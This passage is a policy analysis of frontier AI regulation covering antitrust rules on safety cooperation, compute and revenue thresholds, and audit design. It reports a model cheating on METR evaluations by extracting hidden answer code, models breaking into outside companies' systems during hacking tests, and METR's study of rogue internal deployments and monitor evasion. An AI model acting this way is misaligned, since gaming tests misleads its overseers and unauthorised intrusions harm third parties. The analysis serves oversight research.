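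Otherwise a court would apply the "rule of reason" and weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Safety arguments tend to do badly under that test too. One antitrust expert consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers justify a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work endangered the public.

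The obstacle matters most when a company would do more if its rivals did too. The US government currently asks developers for a voluntary 30-day review before they release a frontier model. Just Security describes a hypothetical in which several companies would each offer more time but fear falling behind if they do so alone. Agreeing to offer it together would solve this problem, but their lawyers would probably forbid such an agreement.

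Concern about antitrust law seems to limit even discussion between developers. Meserole testified that members of the Frontier Model Forum had been cautious about discussing how to identify "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. The Justice Department and the FTC had added to the legal uncertainty in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

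OpenAI is less worried. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. These views are fairly easy to reconcile because the talks, according to Asianet Newsable, appear to concern cooperation on safety rather than a joint slowdown. Exchanging information about a danger is much easier to defend than agreeing to delay a product. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

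The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff, would protect two kinds of cooperation between companies. They could share information about specified risks, including weapons development and the loss of human control over AI. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models, if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

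The bill's safeguards are fairly strict. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an agreement that seems likely to increase the risks overall. But the companies only have to give notice of an agreement, not wait for approval, and the Justice Department must keep the notice from the public, so a smaller competitor might not learn what the leaders had agreed until it noticed the effects.

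Google and several AI safety groups have endorsed the bill, according to Senator Adam Schiff's office (*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). The Just Security article also supports it, though its authors advised the sponsors and had developed a similar proposal.

Accounts of the bill's progress differ. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. According to Asianet Newsable, Bloomberg's source said the Banks–Schiff bill had been incorporated into the defence bill. Neither report described an exemption already in force.

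Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't say how many people answered, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

Guidance would be quicker than legislation and easier to withdraw if companies abused it, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. A lawsuit has already challenged alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

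An exemption seems worth having for urgent warnings between companies, but it would do less to keep them to a slowdown. The Banks–Schiff bill would make it lawful to agree to a delay, but it wouldn't provide anyone to check compliance or any penalty for breaking the agreement. A company could sign, continue training in secret and gain whatever its rivals gave up. Another of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation in advance, which would deal with both problems. If a law required every covered developer to hold back a dangerous model, the companies would need no agreement with each other, and the government could inspect and fine them.

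## Which developers and models the rules reach

The AI safety laws passed so far put most of their duties on a handful of large companies, on the premise that theirs are the models that could cause mass harm. If a developer just outside the definition can release an equally dangerous model, the law fails to cover part of the danger, and the companies it does cover have less assurance that their rivals must be careful too.

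### Where the laws draw the line

California, New York and Illinois now use almost identical definitions of the developers and models they regulate. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026. Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), cited here in its engrossed version, which predates the governor's signature. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that he signed the law on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, while California's SB 53 already applies.

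The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that the EU's approach differs. Anthropic has also given members of Congress a private draft of a federal bill. The bill builds on the company's June 2026 framework, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports the thresholds in that framework.

| Law or bill | Compute threshold | Revenue or spending threshold | Duties on cloud suppliers | Sources |
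|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500m in the previous calendar year, including affiliates, for the full duties | None | AGORA; CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | None | New York State Senate; CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | None | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption; smaller models can be designated | None | None | Center for Data Innovation; CSIS |
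| Anthropic's proposed federal bill | "Very large models", with no figure given | Over $500m a year from AI, or over $1bn a year spent on AI research | None described | Baker Botts |

In the three states, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10^26 operations, so the duties apply before the model is finished. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if its revenue is also above $500 million. In New York and Illinois, smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to report incidents or publish documents.

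Google and Amazon would owe duties for frontier models they train themselves, but not for models customers train on their machines. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have imposed duties on them for customers' training too.

The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the EU has no revenue threshold. The EU therefore presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, although the model falls below California's threshold for a frontier model. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

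None of these numbers marks a point where models are known to become dangerous. The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 threshold in 2023, when no model on the market had crossed it. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the same figure in SB 1047 as a rough proxy for the generation after GPT-4. Legislators added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to spare startups, then raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to California State Assembly analyses.

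They also removed the California Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, and whether outsiders can check. The European Commission can amend its own compute threshold as chips and training methods improve. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

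### Capability gained after training

Training compute is a worse guide to what a model can do than it used to be. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe several kinds of "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from the underlying model.

One kind comes from using more computing to answer each question. A model can reason at length before it answers, or make many attempts and pick the best. Producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes roughly two operations for each of the model's parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 operations on a 1,000-token answer, and 2 × 10^17 if the user lets it generate a million tokens. The longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails, but the thresholds count only the operations used in training.

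OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Its smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen below SB 1047's 10^26 threshold.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computing when it answers. Goemans and colleagues give more concrete examples. By combining many attempts, a version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters performed on a par with larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although DeepSeek reported this result itself and benchmarks can overstate a model's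 ability. Goemans and colleagues add that extra computing at use can replace training only within limits.

Other gains come from the software around a model, often called a scaffold, which can give it tools or coordinate several copies of it. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to find a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its own scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code. Building a scaffold doesn't make anyone a frontier developer under the state laws, because it involves no training.

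Restricted data can also make a model more capable. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data sets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. A laboratory with unpublished data on pathogens might be able to turn a fairly ordinary model into a dangerous one.

The state laws also count the computing a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main training run. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by stopping the main run at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest of the training as "improvements". But fine-tuning on a small specialist data set uses very little computing, even when it improves the model a lot.

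Ball and Ramakrishnan also raise two cases that may soon matter more. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, counting all of its computing as training could bring many popular models under the rules even though they aren't especially capable. A developer might also use a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then train a powerful successor below the threshold. The state definitions don't settle whether that successor should count as a covered model.

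### Cheaper training and copied models

As training becomes more efficient, the compute needed for a dangerous capability can fall below a fixed threshold. If that compute halves each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2028 by one that takes 5 × 10^25. The later model would fall outside all three state laws, though it could do the same harm.

Developers can also start from someone else's capable model and distil it into a smaller one, remove its least important parameters, or store its parameters less precisely. The Center for Data Innovation notes that these methods preserve much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost.

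New York's law originally covered distilled models. It also required a model to have cost at least $100 million in compute. The March 2026 amendments replaced both provisions with California's wording, which widened the law by removing the cost requirement but narrowed it by excluding distilled models. The two states now treat companies more alike, partly because neither law covers distilled models.

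Small differences in wording may matter when a startup adapts a published model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold. A startup that downloads a finished model and adds a little training probably isn't one. The Illinois definition leaves out those words and counts the original training run toward the threshold, so a court there could conceivably decide that the startup is a frontier developer.

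The threshold may also eventually cover many more models than its designers expected. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to pass 10^26. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center considers this coverage too broad and wants Congress to direct a federal body to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities.

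Counting models overstates the burden, since one company may release dozens of them and only large companies owe the full duties. A model may also still need scrutiny after it falls behind the leaders. One that can help a novice make a biological weapon can still do so when 200 others can, though releasing it would then add less to the danger. A capability-based definition would handle these cases better in principle, but it would bring back the incentive for developers not to look for dangerous capabilities.

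### Companies the revenue line misses

The state laws use a developer's revenue from the preceding calendar year. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, so it could release several models in 2027 without having to write or follow a safety framework. In Illinois, its audit duty would begin 90 days after that January date.

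A developer with no product to sell could stay outside the revenue-based rules indefinitely. Investors might give it billions of dollars to train one very capable model for its own use, and it would still have no revenue. It would have to report critical incidents in the three states, but it wouldn't need a framework for managing the risks of using the model internally.

The rules count affiliates' revenue as part of a developer's own. SpaceX controls xAI, so SpaceX's revenue counts towards xAI's, and xAI could not avoid the full duties just because sales of Grok were modest.

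Anthropic's proposed spending threshold would cover a rich developer without revenue, and would probably cover a fast-growing one earlier than a revenue threshold would, because developers pay for computing before they can sell the result. But $1 billion is a high threshold. An AI chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, but runs at 40% of that speed, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, the states' compute threshold. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the training run would cost about $140 million. Failed runs, experiments and salaries would add a lot, but a frugal company could probably cross the states' threshold and remain below both of Anthropic's financial thresholds.

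### Model-based and company-based coverage

A company-based rule works best for small but capable models from large developers, such as o1-mini. The developer's spending or revenue already brings it under the rule, so nobody has to calculate how much compute went into each model. This also holds if the developer adds a scaffold or has the model use more compute per answer.

The state laws lack much of this advantage because a large developer's framework has to cover only its "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI could be covered by the law and still not need a framework for a small reasoning model. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but don't require it.

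A model-based rule works better for a newcomer with little revenue and one enormous model, because it covers the company as soon as training starts. A revenue threshold would miss the company, and an annual spending threshold would cover it only if set low enough.

Neither approach reaches a small company that cheaply distils a dangerous model. The EU's rules can reach such a company, because they let the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold. But the Commission first has to find out about the model, and designation may come too late if the model's parameters are already public.

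The states impose their full duties only when both the model and the company are large, so their rules have the gaps of both approaches. A better rule would cover all general-purpose models of any company that spends heavily on AI research, and let an official designate others on evidence of danger. Fewer equally dangerous models would go uncovered, but the official would have more discretion over whom to cover.

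### Foreign developers

New York's law applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, regardless of where they are headquartered. Illinois prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. The EU's rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

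Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard, because developers offer advanced models across the country. That seems right for American companies, since a developer like OpenAI is very unlikely to leave California to avoid publishing a framework.

It is harder to make a foreign company comply. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed, so a missing name should be easy to notice. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year), plus the fees it owes. The state's attorney general would have to sue to get larger fines.

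A Chinese developer with an American office or large American customers would have something to lose by ignoring the judgment. One with no staff, property or bank account in the United States could probably ignore it, even if some Americans had found its website and become users. The state could try to stop the company from serving state residents, but the company could still train the model and supply it to everyone else.

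American developers may also challenge the states' reach. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that bills such as California's and New York's risk imposing costs outside the state that far outweigh their local benefits. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that prevents states from excessively burdening interstate commerce. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the outcome. They wrote before New York narrowed its law and California enacted SB 53, so some of their objections may no longer apply.

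The federal government is another obstacle. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws, according to CSIS. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Depending on the bill's final wording, developers below the federal thresholds could lose state duties without gaining federal ones.

### Open-weight models and the four-month lag

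The company that trains an open-weight model and the company that runs it may have no contact. Publishing the parameters counts as deployment under the state laws, which define deployment to include making a model available for others to modify or copy. A covered American developer would therefore have to provide a transparency report when it released an open-weight model. A startup that downloaded and ran the model would have no obligations under these laws because it had not trained a model.

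New York's law could apply to a developer in Hangzhou as soon as someone in New York runs one of its models that exceeds the threshold. The developer may not know this has happened.

Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that the developer built into the model. Ansari finds that controls outside the model, such as those on a cloud platform, can survive fine-tuning. These controls don't help when users run the model on their own hardware. Federal arrangements don't fully solve this problem either, since only American companies signed the Accord and the August 2026 review framework covers only closed models.

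How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the gap was about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

Suppose a covered developer finds in January that its new model can break into banks' computer systems, and decides not to release it. Anyone could download a comparably capable model in about May by Epoch's estimate, or between May and August by the institute's. A rule that bound only the closed-model developer would delay public access to the capability by a few months but would not prevent it.

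Those months could still be valuable. CSIS describes reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities across major operating systems, and software companies could use such a model to fix their products before attackers have a similar one. Seven months would allow many more fixes than four, though old hospital equipment might remain vulnerable for years. The institute's estimate can't be applied to biological weapons, where the lag could be longer or shorter and defences such as vaccines may take longer to develop.

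A month of testing would use up a quarter of a developer's four-month lead over open-weight competitors if those competitors kept progressing at their own pace. But if they rely on distilling the leaders' released models, a pause in releases would slow them too. Neither estimate of the lag measures how much they rely on distillation.

An average lag may also understate the risk from a well-funded attacker. Goemans and colleagues warn that using more computing power to run a model can shrink the gap between open-weight and closed models. A criminal group that could afford to let an open-weight model make thousands of attempts might not have to wait four months for a better one.

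### Is it enough to cover a few large companies?

Very few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and new dangerous capabilities will probably appear in those models first. Tests and incident reports from these companies can give some warning to everyone else, including companies and governments that will later face the same capabilities in open-weight models. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. If the main purpose of the rules is to learn about the risks, covering five or ten companies provides most of the benefit.

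The large companies also have the most to report. A rule that covered every startup adapting a chatbot would produce many reports about harmless products, and a small agency could miss the important reports.

The opposing argument is that people who want a restricted capability will go elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues suggest that malicious users could turn to an open-weight model instead of trying to defeat a closed model's safeguards. This is plausible, but they don't measure how many people have done it. Legitimate users could switch too, such as a security researcher whose requests a closed model keeps refusing.

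Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. Rules for these industries can reach models that frontier rules don't cover. For example, a hospital's duty to check its diagnostic software applies whether the software came from OpenAI or a free download. Industry rules don't reach a criminal working alone, though they can still apply to the bank he attacks.

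The risk that customers will switch to developers outside a rule's reach depends on what the rule requires. Customers have little reason to leave a developer because it publishes a framework or reports an incident, so the current state laws should cause few to switch. Many more would switch if a rule made the leading developers withhold useful capabilities for a year, and an open-weight alternative would be available within that year on either estimate of the lag. Such rules need wider coverage, probably including agreements with the governments of foreign developers.

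## What regulators and auditors can observe

The third premise is that an enforcer can detect breaches about as easily at one developer as at another. Currently, most of what governments know about any developer comes from that developer, and some developers volunteer much more than others.

### What only the developer knows

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and releases it in September. During those six months, its engineers may use the model to write code, run experiments and help train the next one. The company knows how much compute the training took, how the model performed in tests and what went wrong when staff used it. An outsider sees almost none of this. A cloud supplier may have records of the compute used, but it normally won't have the test results.

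An outsider can learn a lot with the company's help, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI inside their companies. METR could also read the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

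METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop. A regulator would have needed to look beyond released products to reach either conclusion.

According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, outsiders could verify, now or fairly soon, how much compute a developer has, where that compute is located, where its training data came from, and whether it followed a declared test procedure. Current methods for examining a model's inner workings are not reliable enough for verification. An inspector might therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

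The Board also discusses building verification into AI chips. In principle this would make enforcement more uniform, because a chip could report the same facts whether the developer rents or owns the data centre. But expert estimates of what it would take to develop range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. For now, an enforcer has to rely mainly on documents, auditors and employees.

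### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended the principles behind California's approach, which are based on "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to design and disclose their own safety practices because they know the most about the technology. Government bodies then check the companies' claims. According to Brookings, a think tank, the state chose disclosure over direct controls on what models can do because it believed future policy would need the information.

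California's SB 53 does more to make developers' safety claims trustworthy than to help regulators verify them. Besides publishing its framework and transparency reports, a large developer must send the state regular summaries of any assessments it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The law forbids materially false statements about those risks and protects employees who report certain dangers. But it gives the state no routine way to inspect a developer's logs or repeat its tests.

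ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that this makes enforcement depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. That seems accurate. Singer and colleagues, who view SB 53 more favorably, also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

The state is unlikely to receive tips equally often from every company. Suppose each employee who knows about a hidden incident has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. If fifty know, it is about 64%. Real employees influence each other, so the true figures would differ. But even with the law's whistleblower protection, a developer that tells few of its staff about incidents is harder to catch.

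### Different thresholds, different scores

Enforcers could make better use of published frameworks if they could compare them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some kind of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. Only seven include an intention to avoid underestimating models' abilities in testing, which matters because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. These counts don't show whether the companies followed their policies, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that METR examined.

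Companies' thresholds for the same danger differ. A model meets OpenAI's "high" threshold for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a baseline without generative AI. Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

Suppose a new model gives a novice the same help as a rival's model already on sale. It could cross OpenAI's threshold and probably Google DeepMind's. It arguably wouldn't cross Meta's, because the novice could get the same help elsewhere. Even if all three companies truthfully reported that their models were below their own thresholds, a regulator couldn't conclude that the models were equally safe.

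The obvious remedy is to give every model the same test, but the scoring can matter as much as the test. In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

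| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The lowest would put GPT-5.6 Sol behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest equals nearly seven working weeks. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of the methods but not under METR's usual one.

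A regulator could choose one method of scoring cheating for everyone. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring what a model can do within the rules. When the score is used for a safety threshold, however, a model that cheats more gets a lower score and may fall below the threshold for safeguards.

The evaluator's access affects the result too. OpenAI let METR see the raw chain of thought, which presumably made cheating easier to detect. If a developer withheld it, its model might get a higher score for the same behaviour, because undetected cheating counts as success.

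METR still made a judgement, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI shared. It doubted that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that the model met the "critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. Such expert judgement is valuable, but a company could challenge it in court more easily than a measurement that everyone accepts.

### How developers disclosed the same mistake

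In 2026, models from several AI companies got into outside companies' systems during testing. The circumstances were very similar, so the AI companies' disclosures can be compared. The tests involved Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models' hacking abilities. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular has described the breaches by models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a single issue. OpenAI's much larger attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had a different cause.

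Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began reviewing its own past tests. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents.

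Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had also entered another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Irregular had notified Meta, which promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. Meta confirmed the incident only after The Information published a report earlier that day, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* in The Straits Times.

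Google's incidents took place in May. Google learned of them at the end of July and decided they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Google confirmed them about seven weeks later, after a Wall Street Journal report. By then it had notified authorities and the three affected companies, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

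| Developer | When it learned of the incidents | When the public learned | How they came out | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic published its own review | Anthropic |
| Meta | By 5 August, from Irregular | 5 August | Meta confirmed a press report | Gold; The Straits Times |
| Google | Late July, from Irregular | About 19 September | Google confirmed a press report | The Irish Times; The Business Times |

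Each company decided for itself what the public needed to know. Google said that its model stopped in all three cases, whereas one of Anthropic's models continued after recognising that its target was real, so Google could reasonably have thought its own incidents less important to the public. Google's silence also doesn't mean that it broke the law, which may not count such an intrusion as serious.

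How these incidents came to light is more worrying for an enforcer. Anthropic looked because OpenAI had published, and Irregular then told the other developers. Anthropic's notice probably prompted Irregular to check its other clients' tests, though Irregular was also investigating on its own. A developer that tests hacking abilities entirely in-house has no vendor like Irregular to alert it, so the same mistake there could easily have stayed secret.

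An auditor who checked a sample of Anthropic's logs would probably also have missed the three incidents, which involved only six of the 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. To do better, an auditor would need software that searches all the logs, or permission to use the developer's.

Demis Hassabis, now chief scientist at Google's parent company, has backed calls for agreed reporting standards for such incidents, according to Business Today's *Now, Google Gemini becomes latest AI model to break out*. Common standards would make the developers' disclosures easier to compare, but they may take a while to agree on. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition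 of a reportable incident.

### Four kinds of auditor

People who want outside checks on developers have suggested several kinds of auditor. They differ mainly in who hires the auditor and how much the auditor can see:

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor retained by the company | The developer | Documents and systems covered by the contract | The auditor wants to be hired again |
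| State-registered evaluator | The developer, from an approved list, or the state | What the law entitles it to see | Registration alone doesn't make the evaluator independent |
| Embedded evaluator | The developer and evaluator by agreement, unless a law provides otherwise | Day-to-day work, including unreleased models | The evaluator may grow too close to the company |
| Government tester | The state | Models that developers submit, usually before release | It may lack staff, or see little of internal use |

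In a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, OpenAI proposed that large developers hire an independent firm each year to audit their compliance. The Accord also provides for external auditors. Khan objects that the auditors OpenAI proposes would check whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted report with a regulator.

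A state register would be fairly cheap and would let the government exclude incompetent evaluators and remove dishonest ones. The important choice is whether the developer picks its evaluator from the list or the state assigns one.

The case for embedded evaluators is that a test just before release comes too late and shows too little. METR worries that future models may learn to evade a developer's monitoring, and thinks that nobody can rule this out without deep access to internal systems. It has already tested Anthropic's defences from inside the company, in an embedded exercise initiated by a member of Anthropic's staff. If access always depends on an invitation like this, companies that are less worried about scrutiny will give evaluators more access.

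The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models for the US government. In May 2026 the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give it new models to test before deployment. Within a week it had removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The removal makes it harder for the public to tell whether the companies accepted the same terms.

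OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI's tests compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release. A developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline, so an understaffed CAISI would let models through by default. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment that fails. Khan thinks that with only about five frontier developers, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new private industry of assessors.

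METR's contracts have given developers varying degrees of control over what it publishes. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The four companies in METR's earlier pilot had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact non-public information about themselves and could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it.

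METR also says that it needs good working relationships with developers, that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This disclosure is unusually frank, and the choices may have been necessary to complete the pilot. But uniform enforcement requires comparing companies, so an enforcer would need an evaluator with the legal right to make those comparisons.

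### Who pays the auditor: evidence from Gujarat

The best evidence on hiring arrangements for auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The environmental regulator certified pollution auditors, and each plant chose and paid one of them, which combined a state register with the company-retained design. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of an alternative arrangement, covering 473 plants.

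The researchers left 240 plants under the existing system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Repeat measurements indicated that 59% did, so the auditors had reported at most about 12% of the violators. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

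The trial is strong evidence that state certification doesn't keep auditors honest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. All three seem worth copying in AI. A government could charge each developer a fee, pay the auditors from the pooled fees, and have a second team repeat part of every audit.

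AI auditors face much the same incentive problem. An auditor with a handful of possible clients might worry even more about offending one than an auditor in Gujarat, who could look for work among hundreds of plants. But the trial also relied on an accurate check, in which a technician could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant against a known limit. If two teams disagree about an AI model's ability to escape human control, nobody can yet say for certain which is right. A second team could at least catch invented results by rerunning the tests on a stored copy of the model.

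Randomly assigning auditors would also be harder with so few companies. With five developers and three qualified audit teams, assignments would be fairly predictable, and each team would soon have seen several rivals' secrets. The government would probably need to rotate teams on a schedule and restrict auditors from taking jobs at the companies they had audited.

### Same rules, different ratings: evidence from banks

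Even honest auditors can get different answers if companies measure risk in their own ways, and bank regulators have the same problem. A bank must fund itself partly with its owners' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. It needs more capital when its assets are riskier, and many large banks have estimated that risk with their own models, which their supervisors approved.

In 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, tested how closely banks' risk models agreed. For *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, it gave 15 banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. The capital requirement for the most diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Some of this gap came from multipliers that national supervisors had imposed, but much of it came from the banks' own modeling choices.

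The committee's *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* compared how 32 banks rated many of the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. For a bank with capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted assets, the differences could move the reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points either way, although 22 of the 32 banks were within one point.

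A difference of two points either side of 10% is large. With €10 billion of capital, a ratio of 12% implies €83 billion of risk-weighted assets, while 8% implies €125 billion. The more cautious bank, at 8%, would have assigned 50% more risk to the same assets.

AI developers have at least as much freedom as those banks, since nobody has to approve their tests or thresholds in advance. The banks also had years of data on loan defaults and shared formulas for turning their estimates into capital requirements. There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, so developers' estimates will probably differ more than the banks' did, even if every developer is honest.

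One weakness in the comparison is that the Basel exercises can't show how much of the variation came from honest disagreement and how much from banks' incentive to underestimate risk, which reduces the capital they need. The same problem arises when a developer's tests keep finding that its model is just below a threshold.

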